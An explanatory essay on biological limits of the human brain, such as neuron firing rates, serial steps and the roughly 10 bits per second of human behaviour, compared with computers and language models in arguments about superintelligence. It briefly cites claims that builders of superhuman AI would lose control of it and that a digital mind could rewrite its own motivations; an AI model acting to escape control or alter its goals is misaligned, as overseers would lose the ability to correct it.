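# Biological limits on the human brain and what they imply for human and machine intelligence

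## The comparison between brains and computers

Living tissue limits the human brain's speed, size, memory, reliability and capacity for change. Some of these limits are familiar from daily life, since people tire, forget and can hold only a few things in mind at once. Others, such as the speed of a nerve signal, have to be measured. The limits matter outside neuroscience because of an argument about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. According to this argument, human intelligence is limited partly by the cells it runs on, and a mind running on digital hardware could go further.

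### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through its cell body and its branching fibres, called dendrites, and sends signals along a single longer fibre, called the axon.

The signals inside a neuron are electrical. Molecular pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep ions (charged atoms) unevenly distributed across it, so that at rest the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Input from another cell usually shifts this voltage only a little, upward if the input is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. The shifts add up across the cell and also over time, because each takes some milliseconds to fade. When they bring the voltage to a threshold, typically around −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike.

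When the membrane voltage reaches the threshold, sodium channels open and sodium ions flood in, driving the voltage above zero. The channels then shut, potassium ions flow out through other channels, and the voltage drops back, all within a millisecond or two. The voltage change triggers the same sequence in the next stretch of membrane, so the spike travels down the axon without losing strength. A neuron's spikes all look much the same, so the information lies mostly in when and how often it fires. The sodium channels take a moment to recover before they can reopen, which limits the firing rate.

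The axon ends in many branches, most of which meet other neurons at chemical synapses. There the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that drifts across a gap of about 20 nanometres and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors open or close channels, the cell's voltage shifts, and the process starts again. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, whose strengths vary and change with experience. Most neuroscientists regard this plasticity as the main physical basis of learning. Brain tissue therefore stores and processes information in the same place, whereas most computers move data between a separate memory and processor.

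### Serial and parallel computation

Long division is a serial task because each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the previous step, so a second person wouldn't help. Searching a thousand photographs for one face is a parallel task because a thousand people could check one photograph each.

Most real work mixes the two, and a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl published in 1967 gives the consequence. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish the job faster than one processor does by a factor of

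1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose that nine-tenths of a job can run in parallel. A thousand processors then speed it up about 9.9 times, and no number of processors can speed it up 10 times, because the serial tenth takes as long as before. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, qualified this in 1988 by pointing out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the parallel part is the part that grows. The extra processors then produce a more detailed answer, but not a quicker one.

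The usual unit for computing power is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Computers store a floating-point number as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP/s measures throughput, the amount of work done per second, but not latency, the wait for an answer. A machine with one processor doing a billion operations a second and a machine with a million processors doing a thousand each both run at 10⁹ FLOP/s. But a thousand steps that must run one after another take the single processor a millionth of a second and the other machine one second.

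The brain resembles a machine with a million processors, but on a larger scale, with billions of slow parts working at once. Neurons do not multiply floating-point numbers, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same job. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) collects published estimates ranging from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with the high end for a detailed software copy of a particular brain.

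### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument appears in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, defined a superintelligence there as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition left open what such an intellect runs on, which could be a computer or even cultured brain tissue. It excluded companies and the scientific community, on the ground that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

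Most of Bostrom's paper forecast when machines would match the brain's processing power, by estimating that power and extrapolating the growth of computer speed. Near the end, he compared human and machine minds. He argued that a human-level AI would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, and that once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program and skip the training. He was making an argument rather than confidently predicting a date, and in a 2008 postscript he put the odds of superintelligence by 2033 at less than even.

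Sotala's 2012 survey widened the comparison to everything that might give a digital mind an edge in reaching its goals. A digital mind here is any mind that runs as software, whether programmers built it from scratch or copied it from a human brain, a procedure known as whole brain emulation or uploading. Sotala sorted the advantages into four categories:

- **Hardware.** He imagined the smallest computer that would give a digital mind roughly a human brain's processing power and memory, and counted everything beyond that as an advantage. It could go into faster serial thought or into more parallel thought.
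- **Self-improvement.** A digital mind with access to its own code could replace its algorithms, design new specialised modules, and change its motivations so that boredom no longer interrupted its work.
- **Co-operation.** Copies of one mind could share a single goal, exchange information at high bandwidth and pass skills to each other.
- **Human handicaps.** People rely on rules of thumb that misfire, picture non-human minds as if they were human, and hold some beliefs because the beliefs are socially useful.

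He also said that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. He left open how far digital minds could realise these advantages.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

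| | Advantage | Bostrom's contrast, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Speed of computational elements | Neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second; processors run at billions of cycles |
| | Internal communication speed | Axons are slow; computers can send signals at the speed of light |
| | Number of computational elements | Skulls and metabolism cap the brain; computers can fill warehouses |
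| | Storage capacity | Human working memory holds four or five items |
| | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Neurons are noisy, and brains tire and decay |
| Software | Editability | Programmers can change software more easily than tissue |
| | Duplicability | Software copies quickly and exactly |
| | Goal coordination | Copies can share one purpose |
| | Memory sharing | Digital minds could swap what they have learned as files |
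| | New modules, modalities and algorithms | Designers could add specialised support for fields such as engineering |

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, brought the argument to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The brain's limits support one premise of that claim, that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, argues that machines could come close to the physical limits on every point where brains fall short. It adds that a large advantage on only one or two points might be decisive, and cites as a precedent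 the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains did not differ much from those of the people they conquered.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed the human one. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

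Speed is the easiest of these to picture. In the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Chen (2023) quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is reasonable, since four hours at that rate is about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. Much smaller differences would also matter. Sotala pointed out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

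Adding more minds has a different effect from speeding one up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating. Amdahl's law also applies to groups of people, as it does to processors, because a group works no faster than its members on any part of the task that can't be divided.

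The brain's limits affect some of the three forms more directly than others. Slow neurons and axons limit speed, and the impossibility of copying a brain limits collective intelligence. The link to quality is less clear because nobody knows whether more speed or memory would produce a new kind of understanding. Bostrom thinks a system with any one of the three forms could eventually develop the others by inventing whatever it lacked.

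### Physical, neuronal and evolutionary limits

The word "limit" has three meanings in this literature. A *physical limit* is one that the laws of nature impose on every system, whatever it is made of, such as the rule that no signal travels faster than light. A *neuronal limit* applies to anything made of neurons. By Bostrom's figure, spikes travel along axons at 120 metres per second or less, and no rearrangement of the brain would bring them near the speed of light. An *evolutionary limit* is a point that natural selection happened not to pass, although a brain made of neurons could have gone further.

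According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, physics may leave human brains little room to evolve greater powers of thought. But physics limits the brain through the behaviour of its cells and fibres, so the limit is specific to neurons and a computer need not share it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, focus mostly on physical limits. They claim that a digital mind on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. In their supplement, they explain that this figure illustrates what physics permits and is not an estimate of the work needed to fully simulate a neuron.

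In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why, if some change would improve the human body, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce but would do little harm now. Natural selection favours traits that aid reproduction, which may not be the traits people value. Or the improvement may have needed materials or tools that were unavailable to evolution. Where one of these answers holds, a drug or a medical technique might lift the limit in a brain still made of ordinary neurons.

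### The argument in four steps

Neither Bostrom nor Sotala set the argument out as a proof, but its parts are these:

1. The human brain has certain limits on its speed, size, memory, reliability and capacity for change.
2. These limits belong to biology and not to thought as such.
3. They hold human intelligence down, so that a mind without them would be more intelligent.
4. Machines can escape them.

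If all four steps are sound, machines can become more intelligent than people. Any one step can fail even if the other three are sound.

The supposed limit may rest on an inaccurate measurement or on measuring the wrong quantity. Bostrom conceded in 1998 that the exact timing of inputs can determine whether a neuron fires, so counting spikes per second may understate what the cell is doing.

Some limits may also apply to every thinker. Amdahl's law applies to computers as much as to brains. Some events are also hard for any mind to predict, though *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a later paper on the same theme, concludes that the limits of prediction put little meaningful limit on what AI could do.

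The third step is the most contested. Bostrom argued for it in 2014 by comparing humans with other apes: the differences in brain volume and wiring are minor but the difference in achievement is huge, so the far larger changes open to machines should matter even more. Whether that follows depends on which of the brain changes caused the difference in achievement. Whales have a much larger cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) than humans do, but lack human language and abstract thought. Bostrom had raised this case himself in 1998, and replied that some quite simple difference in how the two brains develop could explain it. That reply is reasonable, but it attributes human abilities to how brain tissue is organised rather than how much of it there is. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an outline of a longer paper by Yudkowsky, attributes most of the difference between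 modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a much smaller brain, to "improved software". If so, making a brain bigger or faster would not by itself have made it much cleverer.

A machine can be free of a biological limit in principle and gain nothing from it in practice. According to a report on brain computation published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, but only with the right software, "which may be very hard to create". Machines may also have less room to improve beyond the brain than the argument assumes. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the brain's use of energy, explains that computers can keep improving long after they match a brain if brains fall a million times short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, but will have little room left to improve if brains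 are already close to those limits. This last objection concerns energy, though, and a machine no more efficient than a brain could still copy itself.

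## Firing rate and the number of steps in a thought

Bostrom's list of machine advantages begins with speed. He compares a fast neuron, at 200 spikes a second, with a processor whose clock ticks two billion times a second. The clock is a regular electrical pulse that synchronizes a chip's circuits, and engineers give its rate in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Both figures are roughly right, but comparing speeds of thought also requires knowing how much work a brain does in the time of one spike and how much a computer does in one tick.

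### Why neurons are slow

A neuron's sodium channels open in a fraction of a millisecond but take longer to recover. For the first 1 to 2 milliseconds after a spike begins, no input can set off another. According to AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, the channels need about 3 to 4 milliseconds to recover fully, and until then only an unusually strong input will make the cell fire. One spike every 4 milliseconds is 250 a second and one every millisecond is 1,000, so the maximum firing rate for most neurons is probably between the two.

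A signal takes roughly 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross a chemical synapse, on top of the time the spike takes to travel along the axon.

The receiving cell then has to add up its inputs. Its membrane stores charge but also leaks it, so the voltage climbs gradually. Under a steady input, the rise above the resting voltage after time *t* is

*V*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *V* is the level the voltage would eventually reach and *τ* measures how slowly the membrane responds. A typical *τ* for a cortical neuron is around 10 milliseconds. The threshold is about 15 millivolts above rest, so an input that would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts takes about 14 milliseconds to make the cell fire. One that would raise it by 60 millivolts takes about 3. With 2 milliseconds of recovery after each spike, these inputs produce about 63 and 205 spikes a second. Real inputs fluctuate and real cells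 are more complicated, but the model gives a sense of how hard other cells must drive a neuron to reach Bostrom's 200.

Slow channels only partly explain why brains are slow, because evolution might have found a faster mechanism. *Brain Efficiency* argues that a digital circuit running at the brain's very low voltages could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons. The essay attributes the brain's slowness to energy use, because each operation takes energy and power therefore rises in proportion to the rate. It estimates that an artificial brain built on the same plan, with a processing element at every synapse, would use about 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

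A brain that runs on 10 watts can therefore have a large memory that it uses slowly or a small memory that it uses fast. The essay argues that the large, slow memory is better for an animal that has to store decades of experience. Its calculations assume that the brain already runs close to the physical limits on energy use, which is disputed. The weaker claim, that the energy needed for firing favours low rates even in neurons that can fire faster, also appears in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*.

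### How often neurons fire

Most neurons fire far less often than they could. AI Impacts estimates their average firing rate from the brain's energy supply. It starts from a published calculation that the neocortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. The neocortex accounts for about 80% of the brain's volume but only 44% of its energy use. If energy use is proportional to volume multiplied by firing rate, the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or about 0.29 spikes a second. A more generous assumption of one spike a second in the neocortex gives a whole-brain average of 1.8. AI Impacts settles on a range of 0.1 to 2, but has little confidence in the method.

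Direct recordings give similar or slightly higher figures. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* describes recordings from 1,854 neurons in people with electrodes in their brains as they navigated a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes a second overall, 1.6 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and 3.4 in the superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound.

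Recordings tend to overstate the average firing rate because silent neurons are hard to detect. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that for decades experimenters pushed a single electrode through the cortex until they found a cell that was firing vigorously, so they mostly measured active cells. Perhaps 90% of cortical neurons fire too rarely for this method to detect, though that figure is uncertain.

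Some cells fire much faster. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites neurons that fire 500 times a second or more, and in many brain areas a small minority of cells produces most of the spikes. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives a maximum rate of at least 150 a second for cells in the auditory cortex. Bostrom's figure of 200 a second is therefore reasonable for a very active cortical neuron. It is roughly a hundred times the average rate and well below the rate the fastest cells can reach.

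The number of steps that fit into a thought depends on how quickly a neuron responds to its input. A neuron that fires once a second on average can still fire within a few milliseconds of the input that sets it off, so a step doesn't have to take a second. The low average rate means that few neurons are active at once. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* divides time into one-millisecond intervals and calculates that a neuron averaging one spike a second is silent in 99.9% of them.

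### The hundred-step argument

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists used this response time to work out what kind of computer the brain could be. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* traces the argument to a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), Feldman called the small number of sequential steps in intelligent activity the most obvious biological constraint on theories of the mind.

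Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) give the full argument in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. A person can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. At 5 milliseconds a step, half a second allows 500 / 5 = 100 consecutive steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and did them less well.

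A hundred steps is a rough upper figure, because the half-second also includes the time it takes to carry the signal in from the eye or ear and to move the muscles that give the answer. The length of a step is also uncertain. Fodor and Pylyshyn put it at tens of milliseconds, and at 20 milliseconds a step, only 25 steps fit. Bostrom writes, in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, that anything the brain does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen.

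A brain that recognises a face in a hundred steps must do an enormous amount of work in parallel at each step. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. When it flips, every corner and edge changes its apparent depth together. Their model is a network of 26 units, each representing one local interpretation, such as one corner being nearer than another. Units excite each other if their interpretations are compatible and inhibit each other if not. All the units update at once, without a central program to check the corners in turn, and within a few rounds the network settles into one consistent view.

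The psychologist David Rumelhart argued in *The Architecture of Mind* that highly parallel machines suit problems in which many weak constraints act at once and the task is to find the interpretation that fits them best. Recognising an object, understanding a sentence and retrieving a memory from a partial cue are all problems of this kind.

The number of neurons limits how much the brain can do in parallel. Feldman and colleagues point out that the brain can't have a separate unit for every line that might join two points on the retina, because a million points give about 500 billion pairs and the brain has only about 100 billion neurons. A neuron can also send only a few bits in the time available, so it can't pass a complicated description to another neuron, and most of the brain's knowledge has to lie in its connections.

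Slow firing limits how well people do serial tasks, such as tracing a computer program by hand or working out a long line of chess moves. People do these tasks consciously, at perhaps one step a second, and need paper when the chain gets long. Bostrom notes that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel. He suggests that a mind could do much better if it combined the brain's ability to recognise patterns with fast serial processing.

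Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected how others used the argument. They believed that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in a conventional computer program, and replied that the speed of neurons affects only how the brain carries out such a program. They wrote that the constraint "excludes nothing". Symbolic programs can also run in parallel, and nobody knew whether the spike was the right unit to count, since slower and faster chemical processes occur in the dendrites.

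Rumelhart answered that hardware affects which programs are practical. A serial computer could be built from neurons, but it would take far too long to do anything except the simplest tasks. Rumelhart has the stronger argument about speed. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the hundred steps don't determine whether the mind uses symbols. But even with their own figure for the time per step, a quick judgement has to use few sequential steps, with the work spread over a great many cells.

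### Ten million times faster, or ten thousand

Bostrom's ratio of ten million comes from dividing a processor's two billion ticks a second by a neuron's 200 spikes a second. He uses it to explain why brains depend on parallel processing, and doesn't claim that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares do turn a ratio of this kind into a speed of thought. They compare transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, which can switch at least a billion times a second, with neurons that fire 100 times a second. The ratio is again ten million. They then allow 1,000 consecutive transistor operations for each spike, which reduces the advantage to 10,000.

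The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the allowance as generous. The simplest electronic model of a brain would record only which neurons are firing at each moment and use fixed circuits to work out which fire next. It could run at the speed of its transistors, but the supplement accepts that it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and it couldn't learn. The supplement therefore describes a spike that varies in strength as it travels and is altered by a thousand interactions in turn. The allowance covers the information that a spike carries but not the work of deciding whether to fire, which the supplement describes as unlikely to need much more than a thousand steps in series.

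The calculation holds as a claim about serial steps if the designers can use as many transistors as they like and arrange them for this one job. A circuit can sum a neuron's 7,000 inputs in 13 rounds instead of 7,000 serial steps by adding the inputs in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Energy doesn't rule the machine out either. By the scaling in *Brain Efficiency*, a brain-like machine running 10,000 times faster would use 10,000 times the power, or 100 kilowatts, about what one rack of AI servers draws today. But nobody has built such a machine or knows how to design the circuits that would make it think.

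We can infer much less from the ratio about computers that do exist, because a clock tick and a spike do such different amounts of work. Suppose a single 2 GHz processor, doing one operation per tick, has to update every synapse in a brain. There are at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so one update takes at least 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. The brain does it in 5 milliseconds, so the processor is at least ten million times slower. If the processor skipped the synapses that received no spike, it would still need about four minutes, assuming an average of one spike per neuron per second.

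The result reverses when the task is tracing a computer program. A person who traces a thousand steps at one step a second takes about 17 minutes. The processor takes half a microsecond if each step needs one tick, so it is two billion times faster. No single ratio describes both tasks, and most thinking lies somewhere between them.

### Serial steps in a language model

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, allow a more direct comparison because they already do much of the work that people do by thinking. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token by running a stack of layers in order, since each layer uses the previous layer's output. The new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model has to finish one token before it can start another. Its serial steps per second are therefore its tokens per second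 multiplied by its number of layers.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot, gets through 10,000 layers a second, which is 50 times Bostrom's peak of 200 firings a second for a neuron. Specialised chips made by Cerebras hold a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) in memory right beside the processors, and have run some models at more than 1,000 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, a model with 100 layers would get through 100,000 layers a second, or 500 times the neuron's peak.

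| What is counted | Machine, per second | Human, per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock ticks against peak spikes | 2 billion | 200 | 10 million |
| Groups of 1,000 transistor operations against spikes | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Layers at 1,000 tokens a second against peak spikes | 100,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Layers at 100 tokens a second against peak spikes | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Words written at 100 tokens a second against words spoken | 75 | 2.5 | 30 |

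Counting each layer as one step could make the total too low or too high. A layer contains about half a dozen large multiplications that must run in sequence, and counting each one as a step would raise 50 steps to about 300. But many services use a small, fast model to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model then makes fewer passes than it produces tokens, so multiplying tokens by layers overstates its serial steps.

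The last row avoids the problem of what to count as a step. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model producing 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second. People speak at two or three words a second, in line with the estimate of 10 bits a second for human thought in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). The model's roughly thirtyfold advantage is large, but it is an advantage in writing speed, not in the time needed to solve a problem. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens take a minute, so a person who finds the answer by a shorter route can be just as fast.

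A model can read text much faster than it writes, because the tokens of a document already exist and it can process them in parallel. The serial limit applies again when it starts producing output.

### What limits the speed of machines

A processor that runs at two billion clock cycles a second has 20 million cycles to produce each token at 100 tokens a second. Most of the delay comes from moving data, because the chips must fetch every parameter the model uses for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at one byte each and the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, fetching them takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can't exceed 50 tokens a second however fast the chips do arithmetic.

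Spreading the model over eight chips cuts the fetching time to 2.5 milliseconds, because each chip reads only its share. But the chips then have to exchange partial results, typically twice in every layer. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, communication takes 2 milliseconds per token in a 100-layer model, and the total of 4.5 milliseconds allows about 220 tokens a second. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the communication time doesn't shrink as chips are added. With 64 chips, fetching takes only about 0.3 milliseconds but communication still takes 2, so eight times the hardware less than doubles the speed, to about 430 tokens a second.

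Keeping the parameters on the same chip as the processors removes much of this delay, so the chips that do this are the fastest. But memory takes up space on the chip that could hold processors, and a large model needs a lot of memory. The brain avoids the problem by storing its memories in the synapses that use them. *Brain Efficiency* also gives a geometric reason why the gap between arithmetic and memory tends to widen. If engineers halve the size of a chip's components, four times as many transistors fit on it, but at most twice as many wires can lead off it.

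Cost also limits speed. Once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply that parameter to many customers' requests at once. Serving them together produces more tokens in total from the same hardware, but each customer may wait longer. A company can sell faster answers at a higher price by serving fewer people on each chip.

Until the mid-2000s, faster clocks made computers faster every year. Each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so engineers raised the clock rate without making the chip hotter. Then the voltage came close to the level at which a transistor leaks current even when switched off, and it could not fall much further. The power a chip uses grows with its clock rate multiplied by the square of its voltage, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. Raising both by 20% increases the power by 73%, and all of that power becomes heat. Since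 then, desktop processors have mostly stayed between 3 and 6 GHz, and AI chips run at around 2 GHz.

Manufacturers put the extra transistors into more processors instead. Sotala noticed that if computers keep gaining parallel power but little serial speed, a digital mind may not think much faster, though it could follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision. Engineers have thus moved towards the brain's solution because slow operations use less energy than the same number of fast ones, which is much the same reason *Brain Efficiency* gives for the brain.

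The essay gives an example using the graphics chips of 2021. One chip could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the network. Storing it would take about a thousand chips, which together could do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies at once, each no faster than a human brain.

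## How much a person can take in, hold and act on

Words per second are a crude unit for comparing people with machines, because a predictable word carries less information than a surprising one. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, accounts for this by measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister applied this measure to decades of laboratory experiments, games and memory contests, and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion.

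### Measuring behaviour in bits

Suppose an observer lists everything a person might do in the next second and gives each action *a* a probability *p*(*a*). The observer's uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits, and a single certain action gives none. Some of the variation has nothing to do with the task, however. A typist who holds a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 hasn't typed anything different. Zheng and Meister therefore subtract the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the context *C*, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

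*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

If someone copies a manuscript without errors, the second term is zero, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist can produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is also about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

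Memory contests test intake rather than output. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so knowing the order takes 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied a deck for 12.74 seconds and later recalled it perfectly, a rate of about 18 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's arrangement, which is 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. The inspection took almost as long as the solving, so the speed of his hands did not limit him much.

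| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
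| Recognising objects in a half-second flash | 30–50 |

The rates in Zheng and Meister's table differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits a second" is only an order of magnitude. The high figures are also the most doubtful. The speech figure is based on sounds, many of which a listener could have guessed. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of 13 bits a second based on words instead. In the object experiment, most viewers named two of the 16 drawings. If each name comes from a vocabulary of a thousand nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second amount to 40 bits a second, but viewers did not have to keep up that rate for a minute.

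Older estimates of the rate of conscious processing agree fairly well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports figures of 40 and 52 bits a second.

The figure for the senses comes mainly from the eye. A cone, a cell that detects light in daytime vision, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, so it can signal roughly 100 levels, or just under 7 bits. Its signal can take about 40 independent values a second, which gives 270 bits a second. Six million cones together give 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina discards most of this before it reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10 million, based on recordings from guinea pigs. Even at the lowest of these figures, the eye sends out a million bits for every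 bit that appears in behaviour.

### One thought at a time

A spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second can transmit 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does. The limited capacity of individual neurons therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The brain recognises a face in parallel, but it seems to make decisions one at a time. When two signals arrive a fraction of a second apart and each needs its own response, people respond late to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. A guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation at a time, although following several would be more useful. Chess grandmasters examine lines of play one after another, even though they would gain a great deal from examining ten at once. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have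 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but that why they can't is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain these limits. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces much of how macaques make simple decisions. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, navigate, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

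They consider an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for weighing many paths at once, and abstract thought may have inherited this habit of following one path at a time. They also suggest that the neurons that seem spare are busy switching between tasks. Making tea, for example, takes about 45 brief subtasks, each of which needs different visual information and hand movements.

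Both ideas are conjectures, but if the first is right, the restriction to one line of thought comes from how the brain evolved rather than from what neurons can do. Computers have no such restriction, since a company can run as many copies of a model side by side as its chips allow.

### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites the reply as an example of how the estimate has upset people.

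Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, estimates that posture carries about 465 bits a second. It counts 14 major joint groups, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × 10 × log₂ 10. This assumes that each joint's position is independent of the other joints and of its own previous position. A walker's hips and knees repeat a predictable cycle, so the true figure must be a good deal lower. It could still be well above 10 bits a second for someone running over rough ground.

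Zheng and Meister accept that the brain does fast work of this kind. They assign it to an "outer brain", which handles high-speed signals from the senses and to the muscles. They find that the "inner brain", which makes the choices, is slow. Sauerbrei called this argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, so the two sides disagree mostly about what belongs in the total. The rate of deliberate choice matters more than posture control for comparing human and machine intelligence, although a robot would also need to control its posture.

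The estimate also depends on what counts as noise. How long a key is held down is noise when measuring typing, but a pianist controls it as part of the music. Zheng and Meister can measure only tasks with a criterion for success, so they leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming. Paradromics objects that such tasks hide most of what goes on in the brain. Someone who sorts pictures into cats and dogs gives one bit per picture, but has seen each animal in full colour and detail.

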